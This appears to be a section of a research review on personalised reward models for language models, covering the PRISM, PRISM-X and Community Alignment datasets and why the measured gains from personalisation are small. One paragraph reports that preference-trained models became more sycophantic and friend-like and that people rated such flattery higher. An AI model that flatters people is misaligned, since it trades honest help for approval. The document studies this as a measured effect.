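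## What has been found with real people's preferences

Personalised methods have produced large gains on simulated people. Variational preference learning, for example, gained 25 percentage points when two simulated people disagreed about every pair. On real people's choices, the gains are usually a few points at most, and one careful test found none.

In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained one shared reward model without gathering people's data in one place, then tuned a copy for each person on that person's own comparisons. Their 40 simulated people wanted answers at either elementary or PhD level, and either humorous or serious. The shared model's accuracy was 49%, about chance, because opposite tastes cancelled out. Ten steps of personal tuning raised accuracy to 95%.

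The real data came from 34 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The shared model was right 61% of the time before personal tuning, and 240 steps of tuning raised this only to 64%. Larger language models reached 70% and 72%, but personal tuning added only about 2 points to each. With 50 test comparisons per person, a gain of 2 points is 34 comparisons out of 1,700.

### Two datasets that record who chose what

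Most research on real people's preferences uses a few datasets that link each choice to a person. At the end of 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, for one of these, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They asked each person to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values, and two about something controversial. Participants wrote their own prompts. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at a time.

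PRISM contains 68,371 rated answers from 8,011 conversations, about 46 per person. The researchers told the models to keep answers within 50 words so that length would not affect the ratings. All participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers created it because they thought the answers in existing datasets were too alike. For example, if every available answer to "I'm struggling with a loss" is secular, people's choices can't show who would have preferred a religious one.

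To test this, they surveyed representative samples from each of the five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each person chose between four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had selected three of the four answers to express different values. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

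The comparisons in Community Alignment were collected separately. For these, the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". On the survey's prompts, this method raised the share of sets of answers with at least one expressing traditional values from 15% to 60%.

Community Alignment also has much more data per person than PRISM. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, who tested signed weights on simulated people, also used both datasets. They sampled 200 English-language users of Community Alignment who had each made at least 50 comparisons, with a median of 225. They estimated that PRISM has about a tenth as much data per person.

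### People judge models trained on their own choices

PRISM-X, published in May 2026, is the most direct test of whether people like models personalised for them. Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back about two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each of them talked with four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B, as Meta released it
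- a pooled model, which was the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM choices
- a personal model, trained with personalised DPO, which gives each person a learned embedding
- a prompted model, which received either the person's demographic details or these plus a summary that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM data

Participants had four rounds of conversation. Three used the same instructions as PRISM, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. In each round they wrote a prompt, saw one reply from each of the four models and picked their favourite. They then talked with all four for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100.

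| Model | Favourite after one reply | Final rating, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on the pooled data. When people picked either the personal or the pooled model as their favourite, they picked the personal one 53% of the time, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. After the full conversation, there was no significant difference in how often each of these two models was ranked first. On ratings, which are a finer measure, the personal model scored significantly higher, by 1.5 points out of 100. People also said they would pay 43 cents a week more for the personal model than for the generic one, and 33 cents more for the pooled model than for the generic one.

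Even the 1.5 points may not come entirely from matching individual tastes. None of the four models used another participant's embedding, so the experiment can't show whether people would have liked a version tailored to someone else just as much.

Length explains some of the results. First replies from the two trained models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 from the generic model and 262 from the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would pick a reply by 57%. With length corrected for, the personal model kept a significant lead over the generic one, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. The prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant. Kirk and colleagues point out that they used small models and didn't optimise the prompts, so the experiment is weak evidence against personalising through prompts.

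Training also made the models more sycophantic: they agreed too readily and flattered people. GPT-5.4 graded the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits, and the two trained models scored 0.50 higher than the other two on sycophancy and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, or acting like a friend instead of a tool. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with more of either trait. Among replies of similar length that were alike on the other traits, one more point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.3 points higher. A higher rating after a short conversation is therefore an imperfect sign that a model serves someone well. These figures combine the personal and pooled models, so they don't show that personalisation itself makes sycophancy worse.

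### How well simulated users predict real ones

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and how an AI should behave. In one version, the simulated user read the real participant's conversations and then ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

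They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.22 means the rankings agree on 61% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. To set a realistic upper limit, they checked how well each participant's ranking matched their own ratings.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Kendall's tau | Same favourite |
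|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 0.11 | 32% |
| Simulated user, participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40% |
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 69% |

The simulated users did much better on averages. Both versions ranked the two trained models above the generic one, and the generic one above the prompted one, as real people did. But the version given the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personal one, reversing the small difference that was most important to measure.

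The order of presentation also strongly biased simulated users. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model in the list best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. For real participants, the figures were 24% and 29%. The simulated users flattered the models far more than people did and avoided politically sensitive topics such as abortion.

GPT-4o was no longer a leading model when PRISM-X appeared, and Kirk and colleagues note that more advanced ways of simulating people exist. But many papers on personalisation have relied on a similar approach, in which a language model judges answers using a short description of a person. Such judgements can show which personalisation method is better on average, but they are poor evidence that a method has learned what a particular person wants.

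### Separating shared preferences from personal ones

Eldagla and colleagues' method, Reward Basis Decomposition, keeps each person's deviation separate from the population average. This let them remove the personal terms and see how much those terms had added.

On Community Alignment, the full model predicted about 67% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 64% for the existing reward model whose embeddings it used. Removing every personal term changed the accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. The whole improvement therefore came from the shared part. The personal terms still added nothing when the researchers dropped the penalty that keeps them small, or when they looked only at the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons.

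Adapting to new users did not improve predictions either. The researchers kept the shared part fixed and learned personal terms for 60 people who were not in the training data. The model predicted 66.6% of these people's choices without adaptation, 65.4% after adapting to five comparisons from each person, and 66.1% after adapting to 50.

A result like this could mean that the method is unable to find personal preferences. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues divided people into two groups with opposite artificial preferences and altered the embeddings of PRISM's answers so that people's choices reflected those preferences. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find a strong, simple preference from a small amount of data. However, the researchers put these preferences directly into the embeddings, and the method could still miss a real preference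 that the embeddings barely capture. They acknowledge that the data may contain preferences that are weaker or that the embeddings represent differently.

They also compared a reward fitted to each person with one fitted to somebody else, a check that PRISM-X lacked. On simulated people with assigned preferences, the person's own reward was about 40 percentage points more accurate. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the two rewards were about equally accurate.

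When Eldagla and colleagues fixed the formatting bug in LoRe's published code, which had given away the chosen answers, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. LoRe's developers told them privately that the bug had affected the published figures. On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training data but predicted only 61% of new choices, which suggests that it had largely memorised the training comparisons.

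### Papers that report gains

Other papers do find gains from personalisation. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each person's reward as a mixture of shared functions, as LoRe does. Its method, meta reward modelling, learns starting weights from which a single small update on someone's comparisons improves predictions for that person. It also puts more emphasis in training on people whose choices are hard to predict.

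They tested it on 1,287 people from PRISM and on 40 people who had compared Reddit summaries, with half of each group left out of training as new users. For the Reddit results below, each person in the training group contributed 100 comparisons and each new user 50. The figures are percentages of choices predicted correctly, averaged over people:

| Method | PRISM | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 64.4 | 67.8 |
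| Variational preference learning | 64.3 | 67.6 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 68.3 |
| PAL | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| Meta reward modelling | 64.9 | 68.8 |
| Meta reward modelling, newer embeddings | 65.3 | 69.6 |

None of the three older personalised methods beat the pooled model on PRISM. Meta reward modelling did, by 0.5 points with the older embeddings, which most of the other methods also used, and by 0.9 points with newer ones. Some of that difference may come from the embeddings themselves, because the newer reward model was already 0.8 points more accurate than the older one before any training on PRISM. The gains on Reddit were larger, at 1.0 and 1.8 points. These gains are small but consistent, since Cai and colleagues averaged over 20 random divisions of the data.

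In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) describe people in words instead of numbers. A language model guesses why someone made their earlier choices, keeps the guesses that help predict that person's other choices, and writes a short description of the person. Ryan and colleagues tested this on choices by 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 PRISM participants. They kept only prompts that seemed suited to personalisation and pairs of responses on which AI judges disagreed.

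With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge, adding the description and some of the person's past choices raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. But a pooled reward model with no information about individuals scored 71.5% and 63.5%. Adding the descriptions to that model raised its scores to 72.2% and 64.0%, but these gains are within the margin of error. The pooled model had the advantage of training on the unfiltered comparisons, though a developer with that data would have the same advantage.

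The choice of baseline therefore matters. In the same tests, three earlier personalised methods built on an 8-billion-parameter model scored between 54% and 58% on PRISM, while the pooled model of that size scored 64%. A new method could beat all three and still be worse than no personalisation. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports improving on the best earlier results on this benchmark by an average of 2.77% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.99% with a 70-billion-parameter one. It can also draw on ratings from similar users, though adding more did not always help.

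The largest apparent gains come from Personalized RewardBench (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It has 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those wants and another that avoided them. The best reward model scored at most 75.9% in any subject area without information about the user, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% to 99% with the user's list.

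That difference of more than 20 points shows how useful it is to know what someone wants when two answers differ mainly in how well they match it. It doesn't show how often answers differ this way, because the users never chose between them. The answers also differed in other ways. Human raters gave the rejected ones slightly lower marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, and simple classifiers that saw only features of style picked out the preferred answers up to 65% of the time.

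Ma and colleagues also trained personalised reward models on Chatbot Arena data and tested them on the benchmark. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, variational preference learning with a user profile got 70.5% of lifestyle questions right, compared with 57.5% for a Bradley-Terry model without one. Most of this 13-point difference reflects an unusually weak baseline, because a Bradley-Terry model built on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter language model scored 71.2% without the profile and 68.6% with it. Without the profile, the smaller model had the best score in this comparison in all three subject areas.

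### Why the gains are small

A shortage of data per person partly explains these results. Ryan and colleagues found that accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each additional comparison from a user, over a range of 2 to 15. Several of PRISM's comparisons often concern the same topic, so they provide less information than comparisons on different topics would. But the personal terms in Reward Basis Decomposition added nothing even for people with hundreds of comparisons. Personal tuning also added only 2 to 4 points for the 34 people in the Reddit data, who had made more than 4,000 comparisons each on average.

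Another possibility is that the prompts already reveal much about people's preferences. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, and a pooled model can learn that people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like a certain kind of answer, without any information about who is asking. Kirk and colleagues suggest this may have helped the pooled model in PRISM-X if people returned to the same topics. Changing tastes are a less likely explanation, since 92% of participants agreed that the instructions they had written for an AI two years earlier still reflected their preferences.

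The answers in PRISM may also have been too similar to reveal people's differences. Zhang and colleagues used PRISM's prompts to try to train models towards each of four kinds of values. Four standard methods worked poorly with the original answers and much better with deliberately varied ones. But the Community Alignment dataset used varied answers, and Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personalisation there either.

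Frozen embeddings could partly explain that result. Reward Basis Decomposition used embeddings from a reward model built for general preferences, and those embeddings may have lost the features on which people differ. They can't explain all of it, because gains were also small for the personal model in PRISM-X and the tuned models of Kim and colleagues, where the language model itself was adjusted.

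The best explanation for all these results is that personal taste decides only a small share of ordinary comparisons. In the survey of 15,000 people, respondents differed a great deal when the answers expressed opposing values. But most pairs of chatbot answers may differ mainly in ways that nearly everyone judges alike, such as how well they address the question. Suppose taste decides one comparison in ten, and a pooled model gets half of those right. Perfect knowledge of everyone's taste would then raise overall accuracy by only 5 percentage points.

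Simulated datasets often consist almost entirely of comparisons that depend on taste. For their test with two simulated people, Poddar and colleagues kept only pairs on which the two disagreed, about 4,000 of 64,000. If accuracy on the other pairs had stayed the same, the 25-point gain on these pairs would have been about 1.6 points over the whole dataset, which is close to the gains on real data.

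Inconsistent choices further limit how accurately a model can predict a person's preferences. In PRISM-X, people's ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the favourite only 69% of the time, and no model can predict choices that the person would not repeat. Researchers could measure both effects by showing the same pairs of answers to many people and asking each person about some of them twice. Community Alignment already provides part of this data, with more than 2,500 sets of answers that at least ten people judged.
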